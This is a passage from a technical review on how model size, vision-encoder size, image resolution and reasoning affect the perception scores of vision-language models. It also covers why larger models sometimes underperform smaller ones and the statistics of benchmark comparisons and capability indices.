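| PrismCaptioner | 7B + 70B | 1.9 million | 78.3 | 45.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5B | 8.8 million | 71.1 | 39.0 |
| InternVL2.5 | 0.5B | 64 million | 83.2 | 48.2 |

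The smaller Extract+Think system beats a PrismCaptioner system with more than thirty times as many language-model parameters, but it is slower than a model that answers directly because it writes far more text. It also loses on both measures to InternVL2.5, which has a single 0.5B language model and about 27 times as much visual training data. InternVL2.5 beats the 0.6B direct-answer model by 17.3 points, more than the 10.9 points that the direct-answer models gain from 0.6B to 1.7B. Much of the apparent limit of small backbones in this study therefore comes from training them on little data.

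### Larger vision encoders under a fixed backbone

Brown and colleagues removed the remaining differences by training everything from scratch, including the language backbone. They gave each model the same total computation, counting every stage that contributes to the final model, and averaged accuracy over 16 visual question-answering benchmarks. The table shows the result of changing only the encoder's size.

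| Vision encoder | Accuracy with 1.7B backbone | Accuracy with 4B backbone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05B | 41.1 | not tested |
| 0.15B | 42.5 | 48.5 |
| 0.40B | 44.4 | 51.2 |
| 0.92B | 42.6 | 47.6 |

Accuracy peaks with a 0.4B-parameter encoder for both backbones. With the 6.4B backbone, a 1.7B encoder did no better than the 0.4B one at any of three training budgets (52.8% against 53.1% at the largest budget). Under a fixed budget, a model with a bigger encoder trains on fewer tokens, so the largest encoders may have needed more training, and the peak doesn't show that they are inherently worse.

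Changing the backbone had a larger effect. With the 0.4B encoder, moving from the 1.7B to the 4B backbone raised accuracy by 6.8 points. Each run used as much computation as a text-only model of its size would need to process 222 billion tokens, so the 4B run used 2.2 times as much. Scores rose by 8.8 points on knowledge questions, 7.5 on vision-centred questions, 5.5 on general questions and 5.3 on reading text and charts. Endo and Yeung-Levy instead found that vision-dependent tasks gained most from a larger backbone. The most likely reason for the difference is that a 1.7B model trained on so little text also lacks knowledge, whereas the Qwen3 backbones were already well trained.

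Extra backbone parameters did not make up for a missing encoder, however. A 1.7B model scored 39.0% without an encoder, as in Gemma 4 12B, and 44.4% with one. Making the encoder-free model's backbone wider, deeper or both, to add the encoder's 0.4 billion parameters, left the score between 38.6% and 38.8%, although results on text benchmarks improved slightly. The deficit was largest on text and charts, where the score was 25.2% without an encoder and 38.2% with one.

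Performance depended on reserving some parameters for images and using them early. When Brown and colleagues put 0.4 billion vision-only parameters in the backbone's first eight layers, the model scored 45.0%, matching the version with an encoder. A model of the same total size, with the same number of these parameters in the last eight layers, scored 35.1%.

An earlier study by Shukor and colleagues (2025) found that models without an encoder match or slightly beat those with one, mainly at small sizes. Brown and colleagues attribute this to a learning rate that may have been too low for the encoder, and to a metric that averaged text and image losses, which hid the difference in vision. Their own result comes from models trained on 224-pixel images, but a model without an encoder matched the version with one when it used a richer patch-processing network on 640-pixel images.

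These experiments don't settle why InternVL3.5 improves so much on some perception tests at 38B, where it switches to a much larger encoder. Brown and colleagues tested backbones only up to 6.4B, and up to that size their results give no reason to attribute gains to a very large encoder.

### More image detail instead of a larger encoder

Shi, Wu and colleagues had already questioned the value of large encoders in *When Do We Not Need Larger Vision Models?* (2024). They introduced Scaling on Scales, which runs a small frozen encoder over copies of the same picture at several sizes. With a 224-pixel encoder, a 448-pixel copy is split into four tiles, which the encoder processes separately. The method then stitches the tile features together, averages them down to the original grid, and joins them to the features of the 224-pixel copy. The number of visual tokens stays the same, but each contains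 more numbers.

One study kept Vicuna-7B as the language model and compared three sizes of the OpenCLIP encoder with the smallest of the three run at two or three image scales. The larger images were enlarged copies of the 224-pixel image, so they contained no extra detail. With similar computation, running the smallest encoder at several scales beat the larger encoders on all three groups of benchmarks, and it raised accuracy on the small-detail questions of V\* by about six points. Larger encoders sometimes did not improve the score or even lowered it.

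Outside vision-language models, Shi and colleagues compared running a smaller encoder at several scales with using a larger encoder, in nine combinations of encoder family and task. The multi-scale approach was better with a small encoder in six, a medium encoder roughly tied with the largest in two, and the largest encoder was better in one. Larger encoders also generalised better to hard or unusual pictures.

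A second experiment by Shi and colleagues, on LLaVA-1.5, allows a direct comparison between a bigger language model and more image detail. The 7B and 13B versions use the same encoder and the same 576 visual tokens. The middle column shows the 7B with the multi-scale method added, this time with real 1,008-pixel pictures instead of 336-pixel ones.

| Test | 7B | 7B with more image detail | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
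| V\*, object attributes | 43.5 | 51.3 | 41.7 |
| V\*, spatial relations | 56.6 | 61.8 | 55.3 |
| TextVQA | 58.2 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| VizWiz | 50.0 | 50.1 | 53.6 |
| MMMU | 36.2 | 37.7 | 36.4 |
| MathVista | 25.2 | 25.3 | 27.6 |
| MMBench | 64.3 | 66.2 | 67.8 |
| MM-Vet (open-ended questions) | 30.5 | 32.4 | 35.4 |

The larger backbone helped more on five of the eight tests, and more image detail helped more on V\* and MMMU. The 13B appeared to do worse than the smaller model on V\*, but the difference was only three questions out of 191. The gain from extra detail was 13 questions, which is more convincing, especially since the 13B gained 16 from the same change.

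Raising the encoder's input resolution gives similarly uneven results. *OpenVision* (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5-style models with encoders that take 84-, 224- or 336-pixel images. TextVQA scores rose with resolution, from 50.4% to 57.7% and then 61.2%, and scores on questions about charts rose from 12.1% at 84 pixels to 15.7% at 336. ScienceQA scores did not improve (76.6%, 73.6% and 75.1%). This agrees with the fitted laws, in which extra visual tokens helped mainly when the picture contained detail worth encoding.

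*Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) tested a task close to BLINK's Forensic Detection. After one epoch of training, a 3B model was significantly better at spotting generated images if it received 896-pixel images instead of 448-pixel ones, or 1,024 visual tokens instead of 256. A larger encoder did better than a smaller one on data like the training set, but slightly worse on an outside benchmark. The two encoders came from different sources, so size may not explain these differences.

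### Fine-tuning models of different sizes

Training can also change how a model's size relates to its perception. Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues, in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2026), fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 3B, 7B and 32B on 13 of BLINK's tasks, one at a time, and measured how each round of training changed the scores on the other tasks. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for improvement:

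$$\text{PGF} = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}}{100 - a_{\text{before}}}$$

where $a$ is accuracy in percent. A rise from 60% to 64% gives 0.1, and a rise from 80% to 84% gives 0.2.

Training on one task helped other tasks more as the models got larger. Part of this trend may come from how the benefit was measured, because a model that starts with a higher score gets a higher value for the same gain in points. Harm to other tasks showed no consistent trend with model size.

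Sachdeva and colleagues found that, in the 32B model, training on any one of four tasks lowers the scores on the other three. The tasks are Forensic Detection, Multi-view Reasoning, Object Localization and Semantic Correspondence (matching points between pictures of similar objects). The first three are among the five BLINK tasks on which larger models score below smaller ones in at least three families. The other two of those five, Jigsaw and Relative Reflectance, belong to a group of nine tasks that help each other. A developer's choice of training examples could therefore lower a model's accuracy on the first three tasks, whatever its size. Nobody has tested whether this happened in the released families.

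## Tests of why a larger model can do worse

A larger model may do worse than a smaller one because of the training examples its developer chose. Researchers have also proposed that the larger model answers without enough reasoning, is distracted by irrelevant content, favours certain positions among the answer options, or lets its knowledge of the world override the picture. They have tested some of these explanations on cases where the larger model did worse, but others only on new images or on models of a single size.

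### Too little reasoning

The main Saxena experiment required an immediate answer, so a larger model might have lost because it could not work through the problem first. To test this, Saxena and colleagues asked both models in each of the 375 cases the same questions again, telling them to think step by step before answering. They then used the new answers to recalculate Net, the number of questions by which the smaller model led.

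The median Net fell from 8 to 0. The smaller model still led by 5 or more in 96 cases (25.6%), the larger model led by 5 or more in 101, and neither did in the other 178. The larger models now correctly answered 43.5% of the questions they had lost.

| Benchmark | Cases | Smaller model still ahead by 5 or more | Larger model now ahead by 5 or more | Median Net, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
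| MME | 35 | 17 (48.6%) | 7 | 7, 4 |
| BLINK | 95 | 40 (42.1%) | 17 | 10, 3 |
| MMT-Bench | 87 | 22 (25.3%) | 16 | 7, 0 |
| ScienceQA | 17 | 2 (11.8%) | 6 | 8, −2 |
| MMMU, test | 105 | 8 (7.6%) | 41 | 7, −3 |
| MMMU, development and validation | 10 | 1 (10.0%) | 2 | 6, −1 |
| MMBench | 14 | 1 (7.1%) | 10 | 12, −14 |
| AI2D | 9 | 3 (33.3%) | 1 | 6, 1 |
| MathVista | 3 | 2 (66.7%) | 1 | 7, 5 |

Saxena and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model more when it has recognised what is in a picture and must work something out from it than when it struggles to get the answer from the picture. The scores on BLINK, MME and MMMU fit this idea, but the MMBench scores don't. Eight of the 14 MMBench cases are in the benchmark's coarse perception category, and at most one of the eight survived.

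Some of the drop in Net came from the smaller models getting worse. On average, the larger models gained 5.2 points and the smaller ones lost 3.9, and the smaller model lost accuracy in 251 of the 375 cases. Part of this shift would have happened even if reasoning made no difference. Each case was selected because the smaller model led, and some of those leads were luck. New answers remove some of that luck, lowering the smaller model's score and raising the larger one's. Repeating the experiment with a reworded prompt that still asked for an immediate answer would show how much of the shift came from luck, but the researchers did not test this.

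Luck may also explain part of the difference between benchmarks. Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B leads the 235B-A22B on MME's Scene subtask by a Net of 10, from a split of 14 to 4. Gemma 3 12B leads the 27B by the same Net on Fluid Mechanics in MMMU, but from a split of 49 to 39. Two equally good models would produce a split at least as favourable to the smaller one about 1.5% of the time in the first case and 17% in the second. Leads like the one on Fluid Mechanics are more likely to vanish in a re-run.

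With step-by-step reasoning, 18 reversals are still significant after correction for the 375 tests, compared with 54 without it. On Forensic Detection, reasoning changed Qwen3-VL 4B's lead over the 235B-A22B from 20 questions to 16, and the 8B's lead from 14 to 17. On Relative Reflectance, the 32B's lead over the 235B-A22B fell from 17 to 8. Too little reasoning is a poor explanation for the two leads on Forensic Detection.

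This explanation fits Gemma 3 better, since only two of its 26 cases remained. Ten of the 26 were on ScienceQA, including the collapses on particle motion and basic economics, so at least eight of those ten disappeared. The 27B model seems to have had the ability to handle most of these topics but did not use it when it had to answer immediately.

The two conditions partly overlapped. Some models reasoned at length even when the prompt asked for only a letter, as both sizes of Molmo 2 did on one Jigsaw question. Conversely, InternVL3.5 answered 98 to 99% of the AI2D questions with just a letter despite being told to reason, so the AI2D row hardly tests reasoning.

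### When reasoning lowers accuracy

More reasoning can also make perception worse. Goyal and colleagues ran four sizes of Qwen3.5 on DistortBench, the test of damaged photographs, with reasoning off and on. They also compared the standard and thinking versions of Kimi-VL, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters.

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Change (points) | Replies with no usable answer when reasoning (%) |
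|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 56.1 | 53.1 | −3.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 51.8 | 55.0 | +3.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 61.9 | 58.2 | −3.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 56.8 | 54.6 | −2.2 | 1.3 |
| Kimi-VL A3B | 52.4 | 44.0 | −8.4 | 3.4 |

Reasoning lowered the score in four of the five pairs. Some replies had no usable answer because the model used all 8,192 tokens it was allowed on reasoning, and the accuracy figures exclude those replies. Counting them as wrong would lower each Qwen3.5 score by less than a point and Kimi-VL's by 1.5 points.

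With reasoning, the three dense Qwen3.5 models score higher the larger they are. The 4B no longer beats the 9B, because the 4B gets worse with reasoning and the 9B gets better. The same happened on average in the Saxena cases.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that a model recognises damage by sight and that a chain of reasoning only adds noise. If so, reasoning should lower accuracy at every strength of damage, but the 27B's scores fit this only partly. Reasoning lowered its accuracy from 64.7% to 47.5% at the mildest level and from 73.0% to 66.6% at the strongest. Its overall scores imply that average accuracy at the three levels in between rose slightly, from 57.3% to about 59%. Another possibility is that the model tends to choose "very mild" or "very strong" when it answers directly, which helps only when one of those labels is correct, and that reasoning weakens this tendency.

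These losses depend on the kind of task. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that standard text-model methods for using more computation on each answer also work well for vision-language models, especially small ones, on reasoning tasks. The smaller models in the Saxena re-run probably lost accuracy partly because their original scores were unusually high.

### Distracting content

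Irrelevant content is another possible cause of errors. To measure its effect, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, created more than 277,000 test images. They started with 4,050 photographs that each show one main object, such as a bird, and used an image generator to add one to four other objects. Some additions fit the main object (a birdcage beside a bird), some suggest a different class (a birdcage beside a car), and some are unrelated (a television). A second set adds figures, handwritten formulas or sentences to mathematics problems.

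Bae and colleagues had four reasoning models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer each question five times. They ranked the five answers by reasoning length and calculated accuracy for each rank. Every rank covers the same questions, so harder questions can't make long reasoning look worse than it is.

Extra objects lowered accuracy without making the reasoning much longer. In the photographs, objects that suggested a different class did the most harm, and objects that fit the main one did little or none. Irrelevant sentences in the question, by contrast, made the models reason for longer, and much of the loss in accuracy came with the longer reasoning. Text drawn into the picture acted like an extra object, so the effect on reasoning length depended on whether the distraction was in the image or the prompt.

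*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found the same link between distraction and reasoning length in text-only tasks. Without distractors, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy on two benchmarks and higher accuracy on two others. With misleading passages added, it was associated with lower accuracy on all four.

The models made more mistakes when more of their reasoning described the extra objects. Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy was close to zero when more than half of the visual details in its reasoning described these objects, and above 97% when less than a fifth did. Accuracy improved when Bae and colleagues stopped the model from attending to those details while it wrote its final answer, which suggests that the details influence the answer rather than just accompany a mistake the model has already made. Telling the models to identify the main object first and reason only from its features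 raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 points.

Bae and colleagues did not compare model sizes, so their results can't show whether larger models are easier to distract. Saxena and colleagues propose that the reversals on MMMU and MMT-Bench happen because plausible wrong answer options distract the larger models. For example, one MMMU question asks for the expected return on a share that costs $35, pays no dividend and should be worth $45 in a year. Gemma 3 4B chooses the correct answer, 28.57% (10/35), while the 12B chooses 27.39%. Replacing the plausible wrong options with implausible ones would test this explanation, but Saxena and colleagues did not do so.

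### The order of the answer options

A model that tends to pick the first or last option can score higher or lower on a multiple-choice test for reasons unrelated to the picture. Both models in each comparison were given the options in the same order, so this tendency could create a gap only if it differed between them.

To check for this, Saxena and colleagues reordered the answer options when they re-ran the six strongest BLINK cases, using several orders where there were four options. The table shows how many more questions the smaller model answered correctly than the larger one.

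| Task and models | Main run | Re-run, original order | Re-run, options rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, Qwen3-VL 4B and 30B-A3B | 36 | 25 | 25 |
| Jigsaw, Qwen3-VL 4B and 32B | 33 | 30 | 9 |
| Jigsaw, Molmo 2 4B and 8B | 31 | 32 | 40 |
| Forensic Detection, InternVL3.5 2B and 30B-A3B | 30 | 28 | 18 to 24 |
| Multi-view Reasoning, Qwen3-VL 8B and 32B | 30 | 37 | 28 |
| Multi-view Reasoning, Qwen3-VL 2B and 32B | 29 | 37 | 24 |

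The smaller model kept its lead in every run. Re-running a test unchanged had moved Net by at most 11, and rearranging the options moved it by more than that in only two cases. The larger change was in Qwen3-VL 4B's lead over the 32B on Jigsaw. With the options swapped, the 4B won 29 disagreements and the 32B won 20. If the two models were equally good, the 4B would win by at least that much about 13% of the time. Averaging the two option orders gives a fairer estimate of the 4B's lead, 13 points instead of 20.

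Rearranging the options can show that a model prefers a certain letter, but not that it prefers a certain answer. If a model nearly always answers "left" on Multi-view Reasoning, it will still do so wherever that option appears. The check also covered only very large leads, and most of the 375 cases have much smaller leads.

### Prior knowledge overriding the picture

Wang and colleagues attributed Qwen3-VL's small drop on *KidVis* to "semantic interference" from an overly powerful language model, but they did not test this explanation. As an example of knowledge overriding visual input, they described a five-legged cat that models say has four legs.

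One test is to show models familiar things with a detail changed. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time on pictures of animals with an extra leg, an Adidas logo with four stripes, and flags and chessboards with pieces added or missing. The models answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly but averaged 17.05% on the altered ones, where about three quarters of their answers matched what people would expect of the normal object. Removing the background raised accuracy to 38.14%, so part of the problem was that the surroundings made the object easy to recognise.

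Vo and colleagues also compared larger and smaller models in two open families, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL. The larger models tended to do worse and gave the expected but wrong answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones. This is the clearest support for the idea that knowledge interferes more as models grow.

In newer families, larger models mostly do better than smaller ones. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures that differ in one countable feature, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the normal number. Larger Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models were more accurate on the altered pictures than smaller ones and gave the normal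 number less often. Gemma 3 was the exception, becoming less accurate and giving the normal number more often as size increased.

The Qwen3-VL result is evidence against semantic interference in the same family on which Wang and colleagues based their argument for it, although *CounterCount* tested the dense 32B model, not the 30B-A3B. An earlier experiment on pictures that contradict learned facts found the same trend in InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL. The conflict with the results for Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL remains unexplained. The two altered-image studies compared different families on different tasks. *CounterCount* mostly uses small counts, whereas Vo and colleagues included chess pieces, grid lines and optical illusions.

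Gemma 3 is an exception because all its sizes share one frozen vision encoder, so its larger models must lose accuracy on the altered pictures after the encoder. The cause could be stronger prior knowledge in the language model or a difference in training between the sizes.

Vo and colleagues looked for the stage at which the information goes missing, using a small model that joins a SigLIP encoder to a language model of only 0.5 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged animals using the model's internal features:

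| Stage | Animals: four or five legs (%) | Plain rectangles: four or five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the encoder's output | 95.26 | 99.42 |
| Classifier after the projector | 91.24 | 98.41 |
| Classifier on the language model's last layer | 89.08 | 100.00 |
| The model's own answers | 49.71 | 65.52 |

The extra leg was still detectable in the last layer, but the model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. Part of the failure was in counting itself, since the model also did poorly on the rectangles. The result still weakens the claim that prior knowledge overrides visual evidence because the language model has become too powerful, since this language model is among the smallest.

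Several changes made the models in *CounterCount* rely more on the picture, but none helped much. Blurring everything except the feature to be counted and warning the models that some pictures had been edited each raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 4.3 points. Letting a small and a large model from each of two families reason before answering raised it by 3.8 points. Replacing the name of the subject with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", changed almost nothing, so the models get the expected number from recognising the picture, not from reading the question. They gave the normal number for 64 to 67% of pictures with a part removed, compared with 22 to 36% of those with a part added.

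### Differences that nobody has isolated

The remaining explanations concern how developers design and train the models. Released models differ in several of these ways at once, and the evidence for each explanation is indirect.

Reversals make up 6.1% of the comparisons in which the larger model has less than twice the active parameters of the smaller, and 2.9% of the rest. Nearly all pairs in the first group include a mixture-of-experts model, so some of the excess comes from ranking models by total parameters. The way a model routes tokens to its experts could also matter, but the mixture-of-experts models were also trained differently from the dense ones. A mixture-of-experts model can still have good perception, since Kimi-VL A3B nearly matches the dense InternVL3.5 38B on DistortBench.

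Small tests can easily mislead, as one of the sharpest drops of this kind shows. On the 29 Mechanics of Materials questions in MMMU's development and validation set, InternVL3.5 scores 62.1% at 38B and 27.6% at 241B-A28B, the same as the 1B model. The drop does not reflect a general loss of skill in the subject, because on the 364 Mechanics of Materials questions in the MMMU test set, no smaller InternVL3.5 model leads a larger one by as many as five questions.

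Training data could also cause reversals. Larger models usually see more data, and Saxena and colleagues suggest that the mix of that data may hurt particular skills. Training for a specific skill can outweigh size. Vo and colleagues tested Molmo 72B and Moondream 2B, which their developers had trained to count, and the two averaged 36.02% on the altered pictures, about twice the average of the five leading models. The earlier fine-tuning experiments on BLINK also showed that training on one perceptual task can lower scores on another. Neither result shows that training data caused any particular reversal in the released families.

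Post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason, is just as hard to assess. The Qwen team chose different reinforcement-learning questions for each size of Qwen3-VL, which could give them different strengths. Testing each size before and after this stage would show whether the larger model starts to do worse there, but none of the studies above did so.

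Benchmark contamination, where test questions leak into the training data, could make a smaller model outscore a larger one only by helping the smaller model more. The option-order check rules out memorised answer letters as the explanation for Jigsaw. If Qwen3-VL 4B had memorised the letters, its score of about 80% would have dropped to about 20% when the researchers swapped the two options, but it dropped only to 76.0%. Molmo 2 4B's score rose slightly. The models could still have memorised which piece was correct. Contamination could also have affected DistortBench, because its photographs come from a public collection that developers may have used for training. Goyal and colleagues did not measure this effect.

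## What the results mean for measuring and forecasting capability

Nobody has isolated why particular larger models lose, so a model's size and design don't reveal which of its skills will be weak. Someone has to measure the skill, and a score on a whole benchmark can miss it. The overall score is an average of the subtask scores, weighted by length:

$$a = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, a_k$$

Here $a_k$ is the accuracy on subtask $k$, which has $n_k$ of the benchmark's $n$ questions. Jigsaw has 150 of BLINK's 1,901 questions, so its weight is 7.9%. Qwen3-VL 32B scores 22 points below the 4B on Jigsaw, but this lowers its overall score by only 1.7 points. Its overall score is still 0.3 points higher because it gets about 39 more questions right than the 4B across the other 13 subtasks. Someone who picked the 32B for its BLINK score would get the worse of the two models for fitting picture fragments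 together.

Saxena and colleagues advise people to test candidate models on their own task instead of relying on overall scores. Such a test needs more questions than most subtasks contain.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose two models answer the same questions. Give each question a value of +1 if only the larger model is right, −1 if only the smaller one is, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the gap in accuracy, $\delta$. Their variance is $\psi - \delta^2$, where $\psi$ is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right. The number of questions needed to detect the gap is then roughly

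$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,(\psi - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

The first $z$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The second is 0.84 for 80% power, which means that the test detects a real gap of this size four times out of five. For a gap of 5 points between models that disagree on 30% of questions, this gives

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.30 - 0.0025)}{0.0025} \approx 930$$

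A disagreement rate of 30% is realistic, because Qwen3-VL 4B and 30B-A3B disagreed on 36% of the Jigsaw questions and 25% of the Surveying and Mapping questions. The table shows how the requirement changes.

| Gap to detect | 20% disagreement | 30% disagreement | 40% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,900 | 5,900 | 7,800 |
| 5 points | 620 | 930 | 1,250 |
| 10 points | 150 | 230 | 310 |

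BLINK's subtasks have 117 to 172 questions. If two models disagree on 30% of questions, a subtask can reliably detect only gaps of about 11 to 14 points. A 150-question subtask has about a one-in-five chance of detecting a real 5-point gap. The observed gap must be at least about 9 points to reach significance, so real 5-point gaps that pass the test look almost twice as large as they are.

Small tests also make it hard to rule out reversals. After correction for thousands of comparisons, 16 reversals were significant on McNemar's test, but the test would have missed most reversals of 5 or even 10 points. Detecting a 5-point gap at the same cutoff would take about 2,500 questions. It would take two to four times as many if related questions multiply the standard error by 1.4 to 2.1, as in Mandujano Reyes's simulations of a single model's score.

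Whole benchmarks can detect smaller gaps between models than tests of individual skills can. If two models disagree on 30% of questions, the full BLINK benchmark can detect a gap of about 3.5 points, and the MMMU test set can detect one of about 1.5 points. The evidence is therefore strongest for overall scores and weakest for the individual skills that a user may care about.

### Questions that separate models

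A question that a small and a large model both answer correctly, or both fail, adds nothing to the difference between their scores. About half of the question trajectories that Zhao and colleagues followed were mostly right or mostly wrong throughout. Suppose the results on half of a 930-question test were the same for both models. A 10-point gain on the other half would appear as a 5-point gain overall, and testing only those 465 questions would detect it as reliably as the full test.

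However, removing the other half may discard questions that every current model fails but a larger one could solve. The selection can also favour the models used to choose the questions. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) guards against this by using some of its 30 models to choose the questions and the rest to check the shortened test.

Item response theory, which researchers developed for human exams, offers a more systematic way to weigh questions. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, from the same table of answers. In the two-parameter version, the probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

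$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d_j(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $z_j$ the question's difficulty. The discrimination $d_j$ determines how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models. With $d_j = 1$, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and one that is a unit above it has a 73% chance.

A question's information about a model's ability is $d_j^2\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$. This is largest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly, and about 25 times smaller when that chance is 99%. If every model answers a question correctly, the results show that it is easy for all of them but not how easy, and they don't help rank the models.

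Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, combined this theory with scaling laws. The usual method first predicts a model's loss from its training computation and then converts the loss to accuracy, with constants that apply to only one benchmark. Truong and colleagues instead found that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation $C$, which gives

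$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d_j(a \log C + b - z_j)}}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model, but $d_j$ and $z_j$ depend only on the question, so evaluators can reuse the question estimates for a new model.

Truong and colleagues tested the method on 6,612 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of text-only models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Developers had trained these models on 25 mixtures of data. Truong and colleagues estimated the question parameters using models trained on five of the mixtures, then gave the models trained on the other 20 only 50 questions per benchmark. They wanted to predict from the smaller models which mixtures would work best at 1 billion parameters.

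The method beat the best conventional approach on four of ten benchmarks and matched it on three. It found no useful trend on the remaining three, where nearly all the questions were about equally difficult. In a separate test, abilities estimated from the easier questions predicted scores on the harder ones, as long as both sets measured the same skill.

The method needs fewer models in large part because it uses the probability a model gives to the correct answer instead of just marking the answer right or wrong. In a simulation of the simpler one-parameter version, two models were enough to recover the question difficulties from these probabilities, compared with 64 or more from right and wrong answers. That could help with vision-language families, which often have only two to eight sizes. However, the experiments did not test the method on these families, and the simulation assumed very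 little noise.

The theory also can't account for reversals if each model has one ability and every discrimination is positive, because a model with higher ability is then more likely to answer any given question correctly. Qwen3-VL 32B's failure on Jigsaw would appear as noise, as it would under the fitted error laws. Giving each model a separate ability for each skill would fix this, but estimating those abilities takes more questions and more models.

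### Composite indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, introduced the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also uses it for simple forecasts and for estimating the pace of algorithmic improvement. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

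This has the same form as the item response formula, with a whole benchmark $b$ in place of a question. $C_m$ is the model's capability (its index score), $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 on the scale and GPT-5 at 150.

The formula shows why a benchmark distinguishes well between models only when their index values are near its difficulty. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. The expected score is 25% for a model at 140 on the index and 72% for a model at 150. Models at 110 and 120 are also ten points apart, but both have expected scores below 1%.

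The index is a limited guide to vision because most of its benchmarks test mathematics, coding, knowledge or work with software. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Of the eight benchmarks in the Saxena study, only ScienceQA is on the list. A model could lose most of its ability on Jigsaw without any change in its index score.

Epoch also rescales scores so that guessing counts as zero, and sets anything lower to nearly zero before fitting. This is sensible for measuring general ability, but it would erase the difference between guessing and systematic error. For example, InternVL3.5 30B-A3B's 2.3% on Forensic Detection would be treated the same as random guessing.

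The case for measuring capability with a single number is that benchmarks largely rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. If scores were normally distributed, two benchmarks with that correlation would put a random pair of models in the same order about three times in four. Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlation, because a 2025 model beats a 2019 one on almost any test. Models in one family are usually released around the same time, so the correlation may be lower within a family.

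Similarly, the model with the highest overall score does not always lead in every area. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 but, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, did not lead on software engineering. Epoch AI also acknowledges that its coverage is patchier for smaller models, which are needed to measure the effect of size.

Equal steps on such a scale may not be equal improvements either. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of progress. For example, if all questions were equally difficult, the item response formula would make a rise in raw accuracy from 93% to 98% more than six times as large as a rise from 50% to 55%. A claim that gains from size are shrinking can therefore depend on the choice of scale.

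### Size against generation

A newer small model can beat an older, larger one by more than the newer model's family gains from any increase in size. On DistortBench, the test of damaged photographs, Goyal and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 4B scored 56.1% and Qwen2-VL 7B scored 36.7%, a 19.4-point lead for the newer model with little more than half the parameters. Going from 4B to 27B within Qwen3.5 adds only 5.8 points. Across all the models in the study, size accounted for little of the variation in scores.

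Part of the 19.4-point gap may not come from differences in perception. Qwen2-VL 7B strongly favoured the last two answer letters, although the correct answers were spread at random over all four. The comparison also includes only one older model, and contamination may have favoured the newer ones. Even so, the gap is too large for anyone to ignore when using parameter count to compare models of different ages.

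Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws for text, reaches a similar conclusion about general capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, although computation remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train.

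Kaplan's examples show that a scaling law for loss leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text, and its loss is a good predictor of the model's strength at that point. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and does not change that loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had about the same pretraining loss as each other but scored 127 and 142.5.

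These index scores mostly reflect abilities other than vision, so they don't show how much post-training improves perception. They do show that two models with the same pretraining result can differ widely in ability. Two sizes in a vision-language family could also differ this way if their developer post-trains them differently, as the Qwen team did with its reinforcement-learning questions.

### Predicting a larger model from its smaller siblings

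A model's size predicts its average performance well but some particular skills poorly. The counts by Saxena and colleagues allow a direct comparison. In the table, the prediction that the larger model will do better counts as a clear failure if the smaller one leads by at least five questions.

| Comparison | Clear failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest against largest model, all subtasks | 9 of 666 | 1.4% |
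| Any two sizes, all subtasks | 375 of 10,434 | 3.6% |
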